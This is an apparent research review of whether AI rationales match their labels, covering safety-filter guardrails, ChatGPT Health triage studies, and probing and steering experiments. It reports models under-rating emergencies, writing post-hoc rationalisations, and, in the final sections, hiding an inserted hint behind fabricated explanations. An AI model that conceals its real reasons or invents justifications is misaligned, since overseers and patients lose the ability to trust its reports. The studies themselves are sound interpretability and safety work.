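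Na also built LeanGuard, a label-only filter with 395 million parameters. It reached 82.90, compared with 82.05 for the 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, at about a hundredth of the computing cost. LeanGuard's base model is newer, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. It does show that a small filter can do well on these tests without any. (Na's averages include a third task, recognising refusals, so they are not comparable with those in the table above.)

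Na attributes the mismatch to the filter effectively choosing its label before it writes the reasoning. When Na had a reasoning filter write its rationale again, the majority verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs. Na also trained a simple classifier to read the verdict from the filter's internal state. The classifier's average confidence that the content was harmful was about 0.67 both early in the rationale and at the verdict.

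Neither result settles whether the label depends on the rationale. If every new rationale reaches the same conclusion, the label will stay the same even if it depends entirely on the rationale. A steady average could also hide rises or falls in confidence in individual cases. The comparison on the same base model is stronger evidence because it does not depend on any account of how the filter works internally. But it covers small models and public tests made up mostly of short texts, and Na expects reasoning to be more useful where a policy requires several steps or combines several rules.

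Companies that screen large volumes of ordinary messages need filters that block very few harmless ones. With thresholds set to block 1% of harmless content, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the harmful content and the reasoning filter caught 10.1%. The reasoning filter ranked borderline cases poorly because its confidence was almost always close to 0 or 1, perhaps because the rationale usually contains a conclusion before the model gives its label.

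Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, extended the work to images with a label-only filter called ResponseGuard. It scored slightly higher than a reasoning filter on chatbot replies (77.31 against 76.56) but lower on user prompts (75.91 against 78.71). Most of the gap on prompts came from images, and the gap on text alone was about one point. The two filters had different base models, so the missing reasoning may not have caused either difference.

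ResponseGuard took 68 milliseconds per verdict, compared with about 10 seconds for the reasoning filter, so it is fast enough to check a reply sentence by sentence as the chatbot writes it. Used this way, it stopped 95.0% of harmful replies before they finished, but it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones.

A label-only filter cannot contradict itself because it writes no rationale. It still makes mistakes, and a person reviewing them has less information. Na suggests generating a rationale separately when someone needs to audit a decision. This would save computing time, but the rationale would be an after-the-fact explanation.

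### Reflection on disguised requests

Reflect-Guard, the filter by Lin and colleagues, writes a short "reflection" before its verdict, and its results offer some evidence that reasoning helps with harder cases. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write reflections on 1,000 prompts, given their correct labels. They then trained Llama-Guard-3-8B, an existing safety filter, to write these reflections and the labels. Its F1 on a test set of 1,699 prompts rose from 77.0 to 84.2.

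The reflections were not the main reason for the improvement. When Lin and colleagues trained the same filter on the same prompts with only the labels, its F1 reached 86.0. Asking the original filter to reflect, without any training, slightly lowered its score.

With reflection, the filter missed fewer harmful prompts but wrongly flagged more harmless ones. Among prompts worded to disguise their purpose, it caught 92.1% of the harmful ones, up from 84.5% for the label-only version, while precision fell from 78.9% to 71.0%. Over the whole test set, the published rates imply that the reflecting version caught about 8 more harmful prompts and wrongly flagged about 44 more harmless ones. One harmless prompt it flagged was a request for an editor's review of a controversial academic article.

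Even the gain on disguised prompts may not come from reflection itself, since it appeared only when the model that wrote the training reflections knew the correct labels. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them without seeing the labels, the resulting filter caught 84.8% of the harmful disguised prompts, almost the same as a filter trained on labels alone. The overall difference between F1 scores of 86.0 and 84.2 is also uncertain, because each version was trained only once and Lin and colleagues estimate that F1 could vary by one or two points between runs.

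The reflecting version still missed 103 harmful prompts. In the categories with the most misses, it typically described the request as educational or benign in its reflections. This rationale matched its "safe" label, so these were not cases of under-enforcement.

### How the training weights the label

*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) suggests one reason training on rationales can reduce accuracy. Ordinary training gives every token equal weight. A rationale may contain hundreds of tokens and the label only one or two, so most of the training signal concerns the wording of the rationale. The researchers trained one 8-billion-parameter model separately on each of three datasets and tested each version on all three. With ordinary training, adding a rationale lowered F1 in all nine combinations.

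Islam and colleagues' own filter, ARBITER, differs in two ways. Its training averages the errors separately for the reasoning, the label and the other parts of the output, which gives the label much more weight. ARBITER also writes one argument that the prompt is safe and another that it is unsafe, and compares them before deciding. It scored higher than the version without reasoning in eight of the nine combinations. But Islam and colleagues did not test a version with the new weighting and no reasoning, so the weighting might account for some or all of the gain.

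Several other filters learn from written reasoning but do not produce it during use. *DT-Guard* (2026) trains on rationales but outputs only labels. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) starts with written rationales and compresses them into internal steps that produce no text. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) does something similar with ARBITER's reasoning. The resulting filter scored higher than ARBITER in six of nine comparisons and can reconstruct a written explanation on request. A reviewer would need separate evidence that the reconstruction matches the steps that led to the label.

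## ChatGPT Health: emergency signs in the explanation, lower urgency in the label

A chatbot that does medical triage tells a patient how soon they need care and why. The patient reads the label and the explanation together and then has to act, whereas a safety filter's label usually takes effect before anyone reads the explanation. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which answers the public's questions about symptoms and test results. No clinician checks its advice first, so an urgency label that is too low could keep someone at home during an emergency.

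Researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, tested ChatGPT Health within days of its launch. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported that the tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergency responses. According to Mount Sinai's announcement of the study, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the tool often recognised dangerous findings in its explanations and still reassured the patient. However, most of the published explanations give reasons for waiting, so they are consistent with the label.

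### The responses behind the 52%

Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, making 60 case descriptions. One version gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as blood pressure and laboratory results. The researchers produced 16 variants of each description by changing the patient's race and sex, adding or omitting an obstacle to getting care, and adding or omitting a misleading remark, such as a friend's opinion that it was nothing serious. ChatGPT Health answered each variant once, producing 960 responses.

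The prompt required an explanation of up to 150 words, then exactly one letter, then a confidence figure. A meant monitoring the problem at home, B seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C seeing one within 24–48 hours, and D going to the emergency room now. The prompt also required the tool to use only the information in the message, and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. The explanation came before the letter and could influence it. But the tool ran on a reasoning model, gpt-5-mini, which may have chosen a letter in its hidden reasoning before writing the explanation.

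Three physicians set the correct letters using medical guidelines. They accepted two neighbouring letters for half the vignettes and only one for the rest. D was the only correct answer in just four vignettes, which described either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), in which a lack of insulin makes acids build up in the blood. The 52% is therefore 33 of the 64 responses to these four vignettes. After a reviewer asked for more detail on the emergencies, the researchers added four classic emergencies. The study's supplement gives the counts.

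| Emergency | Version | Rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | Symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Asthma attack | With measurements | 13 of 16 |
| DKA | Symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| DKA | With measurements | 5 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis, torn aorta | Both | 0 of 128 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. Over all six scenarios, the tool rated urgency too low in 17% of responses, and a different choice of scenarios would have given a different figure. A reviewer quoted in the *Peer Review File* published with the study pointed out that most of the variations barely affected the output, so the study did not really amount to 960 separate tests. For the same reason, the 64 emergency responses are closer to four separate observations than to 64.

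### What the explanations argue

The supplement prints excerpts from ten of the explanations that came with too low a letter, five for each condition. All ten responses gave the letter C.

The asthma patient is 36 and has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with measurements, the patient's blood oxygen is slightly low, their blood carbon dioxide is slightly raised, and they can exhale at only 62% of their best speed. Ramaswamy and colleagues read this combination as impending respiratory failure. All five excerpts instead cite the patient's ability to speak in full sentences and breathe without using extra muscles. According to two, the attack doesn't appear immediately life-threatening, and according to another two, the patient is not in obvious respiratory failure. Most then recommend prompt care.

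The article quotes another asthma explanation that comes closer to Mount Sinai's description. It describes the raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor ventilation, but then discounts this danger sign on the grounds that the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure".

On their own, these explanations support C, seeing a doctor soon rather than going to the emergency room now, so they do not contradict the label. If the physicians' standard is right, the explanation and the label both understate the urgency, and a second pass that only compared them would not correct the error.

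The DKA excerpts are harder to classify. They come from five variants, and only five DKA responses were rated too low, so they appear to cover every such error. Four of them name DKA, so a clinician who knows that DKA is always an emergency would see a conflict with the letter C. Other readers would find an argument for waiting: the patient is alert, can keep down sips of fluid, and has normal potassium and kidney results. One excerpt advises emergency care "sooner" if persistent vomiting develops, which implies that the patient doesn't need it yet.

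The contradiction test in *SMARTER* gave the judge only the rationale and the label, and a similar test might well pass all five. A judge that also had the medical guideline should fail at least the four that name DKA. A fixed rule could also correct those four by assigning D whenever the explanation named a condition that is always an emergency. This rule would help less with asthma, where urgency depends on how severe the attack is.

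Some explanations would fit either C or D. Two DKA responses that correctly gave D warned that DKA can worsen quickly, and one of them recommended "prompt medical evaluation". The responses that gave C also warned that DKA could progress and recommended medical assessment soon. A second pass given only those sentences would have little basis for choosing between C and D.

The excerpts also can't show what produced the letters. Adding laboratory results raised the number of DKA errors from 0 to 5 of 16, which fits explanations that rely on the normal results. But four of the five errors occurred when the prompt described the patient as Black. This could easily be chance, since there were only eight responses in each racial group. Race also had no significant effect on under-triage (recommending care that is not urgent enough) across the urgent and emergency vignettes with one correct letter.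 If race did affect some of these letters, the excerpts would not show it.

There is better evidence that the misleading remarks affected the letters. In vignettes with two acceptable letters, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses when the prompt included such a remark, compared with 3.3% when it did not. A faithful explanation of one of those shifts would have to mention the remark.

ChatGPT Health could also show or omit a crisis banner while giving the same letter. For a 27-year-old with suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, it gave C, an acceptable answer, in all 32 responses. The banner, which linked to a crisis line, appeared in all 16 responses to the symptoms-only version and in none of the 16 responses to the version that included normal laboratory results.

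### Right letters with unsupported reasons

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues (2026) examined more of the explanations from this dataset, including those with correct letters. They used ChatGPT Health's existing answers to 78 vignettes, without the variations in race, obstacles or misleading remarks. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each explanation logically supported its letter and whether it added clinical details missing from the patient's message.

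ChatGPT Health chose an acceptable letter in 84.6% of cases, but the judge found added details in 69.2% of its explanations. At least 42 of the 78 responses therefore had both an acceptable letter and an added detail. In one example from another model, Mistral 7B, a patient mentions routine blood tests without giving any results, but the explanation cites an abnormal clotting result.

The 69.2% figure is an unreliable measure of fabrication because Marimuthu and colleagues deliberately used a strict test, which can count a reasonable medical inference as an added detail. In their other printed example, a man caring for a six-week-old baby is crying often and has frightening thoughts of suicide. Mistral suggested postpartum depression, which the researchers call biologically impossible. But the supplement lists "postpartum mood disorder" as the working diagnosis for the only scenario about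 a new parent.

The test is also hard to pass when the prompt contains measurements, because explaining a measurement usually means adding information to it. Only 10.3% of ChatGPT Health's explanations passed with measurements, compared with 51.3% without. When the researchers limited explanations to two or three sentences, the share that passed rose from 43.6% to 74.4% for the older Gemma 2 9B model, but its accuracy fell by 3.9 points. Marimuthu and colleagues call this measure "faithfulness", but it tests only whether an explanation stays within the patient's message, not what led the model to choose its letter.

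The same judge rated only 52.6% of ChatGPT Health's explanations as supporting their letters. If those ratings are right, nearly half did not, far more than the contradictions counted in *SMARTER*. The two measures differ, however, because an explanation can fail to support a letter without supporting a different one. Marimuthu and colleagues report no comparison between the judge and human readers, and they plan to replace the judge with a better one. The excerpts in the supplement are a small sample of errors, but readers can check for themselves whether they support C.

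### Whether the answer format caused the errors

During peer review, the same reviewer objected that the prompt did not resemble a real patient's question, and that the model might give more hedged advice if it could answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledged in the published article that the single letter ruled out such advice. They also told the reviewers that they needed a standard format to isolate the effects of race, misleading remarks and obstacles to care. They argued that real patients often leave out important details, so performance outside the test was unlikely to be better. OpenAI told Pulse, a British magazine for doctors, that the study did not reflect typical use and that the company continually updates the model.

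In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the objection on five other models. Their experiment, first released in March 2026, used 17 new scenarios, with 1,275 trials in the restrictive format and 850 with natural messages. On matching questions, accuracy was 63.6% with the restrictions and 70.1% without them. The difference was much larger in a separate test on an asthma emergency, with 25 trials per condition. When the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 16% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash in 24% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. In free text, all three recommended it every time. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

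Results differed when Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran two models on the original prompts, using all 16 variants of each symptoms-only vignette (asthma and DKA). GPT-5.2 chose emergency care all 32 times, although it had usually failed their own asthma test when it had to choose a letter. Claude Opus 4.6 had passed that test every time, but it chose emergency care in only 7 of 16 asthma trials and 9 of 16 DKA trials. In the DKA trials, it chose emergency care in all eight trials without a misleading remark in the prompt and in only one of the eight with one.

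The October 2026 version adds a closer replication. Six models answered the original 60 vignettes, both in the original wording and rewritten as ordinary patient messages. The researchers asked for a single letter in some trials and free text in others. Two other models converted the free-text advice into letters for scoring. The last column of the table covers the same four emergency vignettes as the original 52% figure.

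| Wording | Answer | Overall accuracy | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's message | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |

This time the models did worse on emergencies in free text. When symptoms suggested DKA but the patient had no test results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not test. The scoring instructions were to judge the main recommendation and ignore its conditions, so this advice often counted as C. Every free-text answer to the patients' messages that scored below D scored C.

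Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew their earlier claim that natural conversation "rescues" triage. They also removed from the title the claim that evaluation format, "not model capability", drives triage failure. They now claim only that the format affects the measured failure rate. The models gave new answers in each format, so the experiment can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored. The replication also tested models through APIs rather than testing ChatGPT Health itself, so it doesn't show how often the product would have missed the same emergencies in free text.

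The correct answer for the asthma case is also in dispute. A physician on Fraile Navarro's team who checked a sample of responses did not think D was the only defensible choice for a patient who could still speak in full sentences. If C is also acceptable, 28 of the original 33 errors no longer count as errors. However, this was one physician's judgement on a small sample chosen to include difficult cases, whereas the three physicians in the original study worked from published guidelines and agreed closely. The dispute does not affect the DKA errors.

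### How a forced choice can create a mismatch

The four letters can't express some sensible advice that a rationale can. Neither "within 24–48 hours" nor "go to the ER now" exactly fits a patient who needs to be seen today, or one who needs emergency care only if a ketone test is high. A model that writes "be seen today" and then chooses C has given a label that is less urgent than its explanation, even if its assessment of the case never changed.

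In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' replication, about 60% of free-text answers made more urgent care conditional on information the model didn't have, according to a keyword count. A second pass limited to the same four letters would have the same problem. Letting the model ask for the missing reading, or adding a "same day" option, would address it more directly.

Asking a model to answer with a letter can also affect its choice. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models the same patient messages with and without an instruction to choose a letter. The instruction lowered Gemma 3 4B's accuracy from 71.7% to 55.0% but raised the larger Gemma 3 12B's from 71.7% to 81.7%. Qwen3-8B also did slightly better with letters, though the difference was not significant.

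The smaller Gemma model answered 14 cases correctly in free text but incorrectly with letters, choosing B each time when the correct answer was C. When the researchers tried every other assignment of the four letters to the options, its average accuracy with letters rose to 69.8%. The original assignment seems to have interacted badly with the model's preference for certain recommendations. The model had no general preference for the letter B.

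The researchers also trained simple classifiers to tell emergencies from other cases using each model's internal activity. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random emergency above a random non-emergency. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was between 0.95 and 1.00 while the models processed the case description. Just before the models chose a letter, it was 0.87 for the smaller Gemma, 0.84 for the larger one and 0.53 for Qwen.

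Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues conclude that the format has its effect mostly near the point where the model chooses an answer, rather than where it reads the case. The fading signal alone can't explain the wrong letters, because it faded by similar amounts before free-text answers, to 0.88, 0.80 and 0.49. The smaller Gemma, the only one of the three models that did worse with letters, also kept the most information about urgency. When the researchers altered that model's internal features linked to the format, at most 2 of its 60 answers changed. Unlike ChatGPT Health, all three models gave a letter without first writing an explanation.

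### Tests of later models

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found far fewer missed emergencies with a similar four-letter scale. The study tested 15 models on 112 psychiatric cases, with all the relevant facts in one message. In 23 of 415 responses to emergencies (5.5%), the models rated the urgency too low, choosing C each time. Their rationales often described severe deterioration or an inability to stay safe, but gave the lack of active suicidal intent or current violence as grounds for C. The asthma explanations similarly gave the absence of an obvious emergency sign as a reason to wait. The models reported high confidence in all 23 errors, so asking how sure they were would not have helped.

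Requiring a letter was probably not the main cause of these misses. When the researchers removed the scale and asked for a one-sentence recommendation, the share of emergencies that the models recognised rose only from 94.4% to 96.2%. Of the 786 wrong letters, 763 were too urgent. The models ranked the cases similarly by urgency but set different cut-offs between letters. Adjusting each model's letters with a fixed rule improved accuracy without missing more emergencies, even on newly worded messages about the same cases. A model could therefore describe a patient's condition accurately in its rationale and still give the wrong letter because its cut-off was in the wrong place.

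Weilnhammer and colleagues also report that OpenEvidence, a medical information tool for clinicians, rated 12.5% of emergencies too low on the benchmark Ramaswamy and colleagues used for ChatGPT Health. This error rate was 25% when the prompt gave only symptoms and zero when it included measurements. ChatGPT Health, by contrast, did slightly worse when measurements were included.

Newer models also under-triaged some emergencies when they answered in free text. In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues put 150 questions about breathing and lung problems to three chatbots through their public websites (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*). Respiratory physicians judged the replies without knowing which model had written them. Among the 50 questions that called for immediate emergency care, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that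 was not urgent enough in 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. The researchers chose equal numbers of low-, moderate- and high-risk questions, so these figures don't estimate how often patients receive such advice in ordinary use.

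## Models that settle on an answer before they explain it

When ChatGPT Health made errors, most of its published explanations supported the letter it gave. This would also happen if a model settled on its answer first and then wrote an argument to fit. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) made this possibility prominent. Turpin and colleagues found that a biased prompt could change a model's answer while its step-by-step reasoning supported the new answer without mentioning the bias.

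Later researchers have looked for the early answer inside the model. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, tested whether they could predict a model's answer before it wrote any reasoning, and whether they could change that answer. "Chain of thought" is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. Reasoning is "post-hoc" if the answer was already fixed when the model began to write.

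### Reading the answer before the reasoning

Cox and colleagues gave four kinds of yes/no question to five models, which have between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters and are now old. The models had to decide whether a sentence contained an anachronism (such as a man speaking into his iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima), whether a statement about sport was plausible, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". The model then wrote its reasoning and chose option A or B.

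As a model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded the activations at the final colon of the prompt, when the model had processed the whole question but written nothing. Using 500 training questions, they averaged the activations that came before a "yes" answer, did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

w = μ_yes − μ_no.

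The result, w, is a direction in the space of possible activations. For a new question, the researchers measured how closely the activations pointed in that direction, and a high score predicted "yes". A tool that makes predictions from activations like this is called a probe. The researchers randomised whether A or B meant "yes", so the probe could not work by predicting a letter.

The table shows the probe's AUC on 500 new questions, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. It also shows how often the models changed a correct answer when the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or with a version GPT-5 had edited to imply the opposite answer. Each range covers the five models.

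| Task | AUC before any reasoning | Answers changed, reasoning removed | Answers changed, reasoning reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports statements | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probe was weakest on logical deduction, where written reasoning helped most. Reasoning raised the largest model's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6% on that task, but only from 87.4% to 87.8% on anachronisms. The models probably worked out many of the deduction answers while writing.

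However, models can still change an answer that a probe predicts. The probe predicted answers on the anachronism task almost perfectly, yet the models abandoned most of their correct answers on that task when the reasoning in their context supported a different answer. Cox and colleagues describe the models as highly robust to changes in their reasoning, which fits the social acceptability results but not the anachronism results.

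### Steering the answer

A probe might pick up a pattern that accompanies the answer without affecting it. To test this, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of w to the activations while the model was writing:

new activations = old activations + αw.

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative α towards "no". The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the wrong answer. This steering changed more than half of the answers. Pushing equally hard in a random direction at right angles to w always had less effect, and the gap was widest in the larger models. Strong random pushes produced error rates of around 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two options.

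The steering stayed on while the model wrote its final answer, so some of its effect may have come from pushing the model towards a particular word at that point, as Cox and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiment shows that the direction affects the answer, but it doesn't establish that the final answer came from a decision the model made before reasoning.

### How the reasoning adapts

When steering produced a wrong answer, the researchers asked GPT-5-mini whether the reasoning contained a false premise and whether the answer followed from the premises. The answers to these two questions sort the outputs into four categories, and the counts come from a random sample of 200 of these outputs.

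| | Answer follows from the premises | Answer does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | Sound reasoning: 5 (2.5%) | Non-entailment: 40 (20%) |
| At least one false premise | Confabulation: 47 (23.5%) | Hallucination: 108 (54%) |

In a confabulation, the model misstates the facts in a way that supports the steered answer. In one example, a small Qwen model was told that Mel finished above Ada in a golf tournament and was asked whether Ada could have finished first. When steered towards "yes", the model wrote that Ada had finished above Mel and concluded that Ada could have finished first.

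In non-entailment, the model states the facts correctly but gives an answer that doesn't follow from them. Another question stated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand and asked whether it was plausible that they were. When steered towards "no", a small Gemma model repeated that limes were the cheapest and then answered that the statement was implausible.

When a rationale supports the label the model didn't choose, a reader can see the contradiction. The same category can also include rationales whose premises are true but don't settle the question. A confabulated rationale does support its label, so the reader would have to compare it with the question to find the mistake. "Hallucination" is used more narrowly here than usual, for reasoning that has a false premise and also fails to support the answer. Some of this reasoning is too garbled to support any answer.

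These figures don't estimate how often contradictions occur in normal use, because the sample contained only wrong answers that the researchers had induced. The mix of categories also depends on the strength of the steering, since stronger steering produced more hallucination. On a second run, the judge gave 81.5% of the outputs the same category as before, and the count of non-entailments fell from 40 to 35. The five "sound" outputs must be misjudgements, since sound reasoning can't lead to a wrong answer.

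### Tracking commitment through the text

A probe at the start of the reasoning can't show what happens later, so Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) took a reading after every step in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*. They tested nine open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on seven sets of reasoning problems. They used the logit lens, which treats a model's intermediate activations as if they came from its final layer and converts them into probabilities for the next token.

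After each step, Li and colleagues counted the model as committed if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3. They then checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text so far. This internal signal matched the text on 61.9% of steps on average. They sorted the mismatches into five kinds.

| Kind of mismatch | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated steps | The text continues, but the internal signal barely changes | 58.0% |
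| Hidden reasoning | The signal jumps, but the answer stated in the text does not change | 19.9% |
| Contradictory states | A confident signal disagrees with the text | 15.5% |
| Silent error correction | The two disagree for several steps, then agree again without any correction in the text | 5.2% |
| Premature convergence | The signal settles at least two steps before the text states the answer | 1.4% |

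The shares are out of 168,302 detections, and one step can count under several headings. "Confabulated" means something different here than it does for Cox and colleagues, because a confabulated step can be entirely true. In one example, a DeepSeek model took ten steps, all correct, to calculate the average speeds of five runners, but the probability of the right answer had been 0.97 since the first step.

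Contradictory states are the kind most relevant to a mismatch between rationale and label. In the example Li and colleagues print, Qwen 3.5 9B was working on a difficult science question. At the fifth step, its text supported option C, while the probe gave option B a probability of 0.72. B must have been the correct option, because the probe tracks only the correct answer. They do not report the model's final choice. If the model chose B, a reader would see an argument for C followed by the answer B. A final choice of C would match the rationale, and a reader could not detect the conflict from the text.

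Training a model to reason can change which kinds of mismatch occur. Li and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Confabulated steps fell from 57.6% to 37.4% of the mismatches, while contradictory states rose from 7.1% to 28.9%.

The researchers also tried a second pass on 40 questions from each problem set, adding "Wait, let me verify each step..." after the reasoning. Qwen 3.5 9B's accuracy on logical deduction rose from 27.5% to 77.5%, but Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on another set of logic problems fell from 87.5% to 65.0%. Li and colleagues suggest that rechecking is harmful when a model has already committed strongly to an answer. A simpler explanation is that Llama started with many more right answers to lose.

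### What a probe can and cannot prove

A successful probe shows that the activations contain enough information to predict the answer, but not that the model uses this information or that later text cannot change the outcome. The probe may also detect something broader than an answer. When Cox and colleagues looked up the words most closely associated with their directions, they found "impossible" for anachronisms and "unacceptable" for social behaviour. The activations may have encoded that something was wrong with the sentence, which would be enough to predict the answer even if the model had not chosen one.

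Interventions provide stronger evidence of cause, but they can also damage the model. Li and colleagues removed the component of the activations that corresponded to the correct answer. In the most affected case, this switched the model between right and wrong on 11 of 20 questions (55%), using whichever intervention strength most changed the answer's probability. Some of the altered outputs became repeated fragments of the answer word.

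The logit lens can also detect an answer late. In one maths problem, a model wrote down the inequality that gives the answer, 16, while the lens still showed a probability of 0.00 for the correct answer. The probability jumped to 1.00 only at the next step, where the text stated that the minimum was 16. The lens seems to have detected that the model was about to write "16" rather than how far it had got towards the solution.

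The probe may have the opposite fault on ProsQA, a set of planning puzzles. The models were almost never right when they had to answer immediately, but were right more than 94% of the time when they could reason first. Yet on one of these puzzles, the probe indicated that a 32-billion-parameter model had committed to an answer by the first step. Either the model did most of its reasoning in that step, or the probe was detecting something less than a settled answer.

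Finally, a probe that tracks only the correct answer cannot detect early commitment to a wrong one. If a model is about to give a wrong answer, and neither its text nor its activations indicate the right one, Li and colleagues' method counts the step as a match. The 61.9% figure is therefore weak evidence about how wrong labels arise.

### When written reasoning does shape the answer

Written reasoning often affects the answer, especially on hard problems. Five of the models Li and colleagues tested averaged 27.0% accuracy without reasoning and 68.6% with it. The researchers also cut the reasoning short and made the model answer. On logical deduction, accuracy was 8.0 points higher when they cut at a confabulated step than at a nearby step, which suggests that the model didn't need the text after the confabulated step. Accuracy showed no such gain on competition maths and graduate-level science,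 and Li and colleagues conclude that confabulated steps in those tasks could still contain useful calculation.

Question difficulty had a similar effect in two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with a monitor that read only the text. On easy questions that mostly required recall, the probes could identify the final answer long before the monitor could. Hard science questions produced more signs of genuine reasoning. Stopping the model once a probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on the easy questions and 30% on the hard ones, with similar accuracy. Backtracking and sudden insights appeared in the text almost only in responses where the probes showed a large change, so they seem to reflect real uncertainty.

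Cox and colleagues had much less success with a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, than with their five older models. Their probe was considerably weaker on every task except anachronisms, and steering changed hardly any more answers than random pushes did. They suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer in their written reasoning. It is also possible that their steering method doesn't suit these models.

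*Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar evidence from reasoning models given maths questions with misleading cues, such as a remark that most students had chosen option A. The researchers made the models skip their reasoning by inserting a sentence saying it was finished. When two Qwen3 models skipped their reasoning, the cues shifted their answers nearly twice as much as when they could reason normally.

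The most direct evidence comes from *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked three reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each of the 50 requests had an item that almost always appeared, such as Albert Einstein in the list of scientists. The researchers then inserted a hint into the model's hidden reasoning, written as if the model had produced it, that gave a reason to leave that item out. An "extreme" hint gave hatred of humans as the reason, while a "plausible" hint gave a milder one, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name. The expected item appeared in more than 99% of lists without a hint and in 7% to 44% with one, depending on the model and the hint.

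These results suggest that models are most likely to commit to an answer early when a question is easy enough to answer without working through it. Many labelling tasks are probably this easy. Judging whether a post is offensive is more like judging whether an action is acceptable, where the probe was almost perfect, than like answering graduate-level physics questions. Na's safety filter fits this pattern, since it rarely changed its verdict when it rewrote its rationale. Written reasoning could affect the answer more when a model has to apply a policy with several conditions or assess a patient with conflicting symptoms.

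### Explanations that leave out the real reason

Hao and colleagues then asked each model why it had not mentioned the missing item. A reply counted as disclosure only if it stated the reason given in the hint and presented it as part of the model's own decision.

| Model | Hint | Lists that still included the item | Replies that disclosed the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Extreme | 26.4% | 5.1% |
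| DeepSeek-R1 | Plausible | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | Extreme | 8.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | Plausible | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Extreme | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Plausible | 13.9% | 14.2% |

On average across the three models, 92% of replies did not disclose an extreme hint and 60% did not disclose a plausible one. Hao and colleagues divide these replies into fabricated explanations, which give a specific but false reason, and evasive ones, which give no clear reason. They describe fabrication as common but don't report its rate separately, so 92% and 60% are upper limits on that rate. One fabricated explanation for leaving out Einstein was that his work was "mostly completed before the 20th century", although he published his theories of relativity in 1905 and 1915.

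The disclosure rates may be too low. The article states in one place that the researchers asked the follow-up question only when the item was missing, and in another that they asked it after all 30,000 lists with a hint. If they asked it after every list, the model sometimes had no omission to explain because it had listed the item. This would affect the rate for DeepSeek-R1 most, since it kept the item most often.

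The printed conversations are also an unusual test of honesty, because the system prompt told the model that its reasoning was private. In one, DeepSeek-R1's hidden reasoning included the hint, a decision not to reveal it and a plan to give a more respectable explanation. When the researchers put the same kind of hint in the user's message instead, DeepSeek-R1 openly attributed the omission to the user's instruction, so it could report a hint's influence in some circumstances.

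Yang and colleagues looked for similar gaps without inserting any reasoning. They compared the hidden reasoning of eight models with the explanation and answer shown to the user, and defined three kinds of mismatch:

- **Self-disagreement:** the hidden reasoning reaches one answer and the model outputs another.
- **Post-hoc rationalisation:** the answers match, but the explanation describes different reasoning. For example, the model guesses in its hidden reasoning and then presents a confident derivation.
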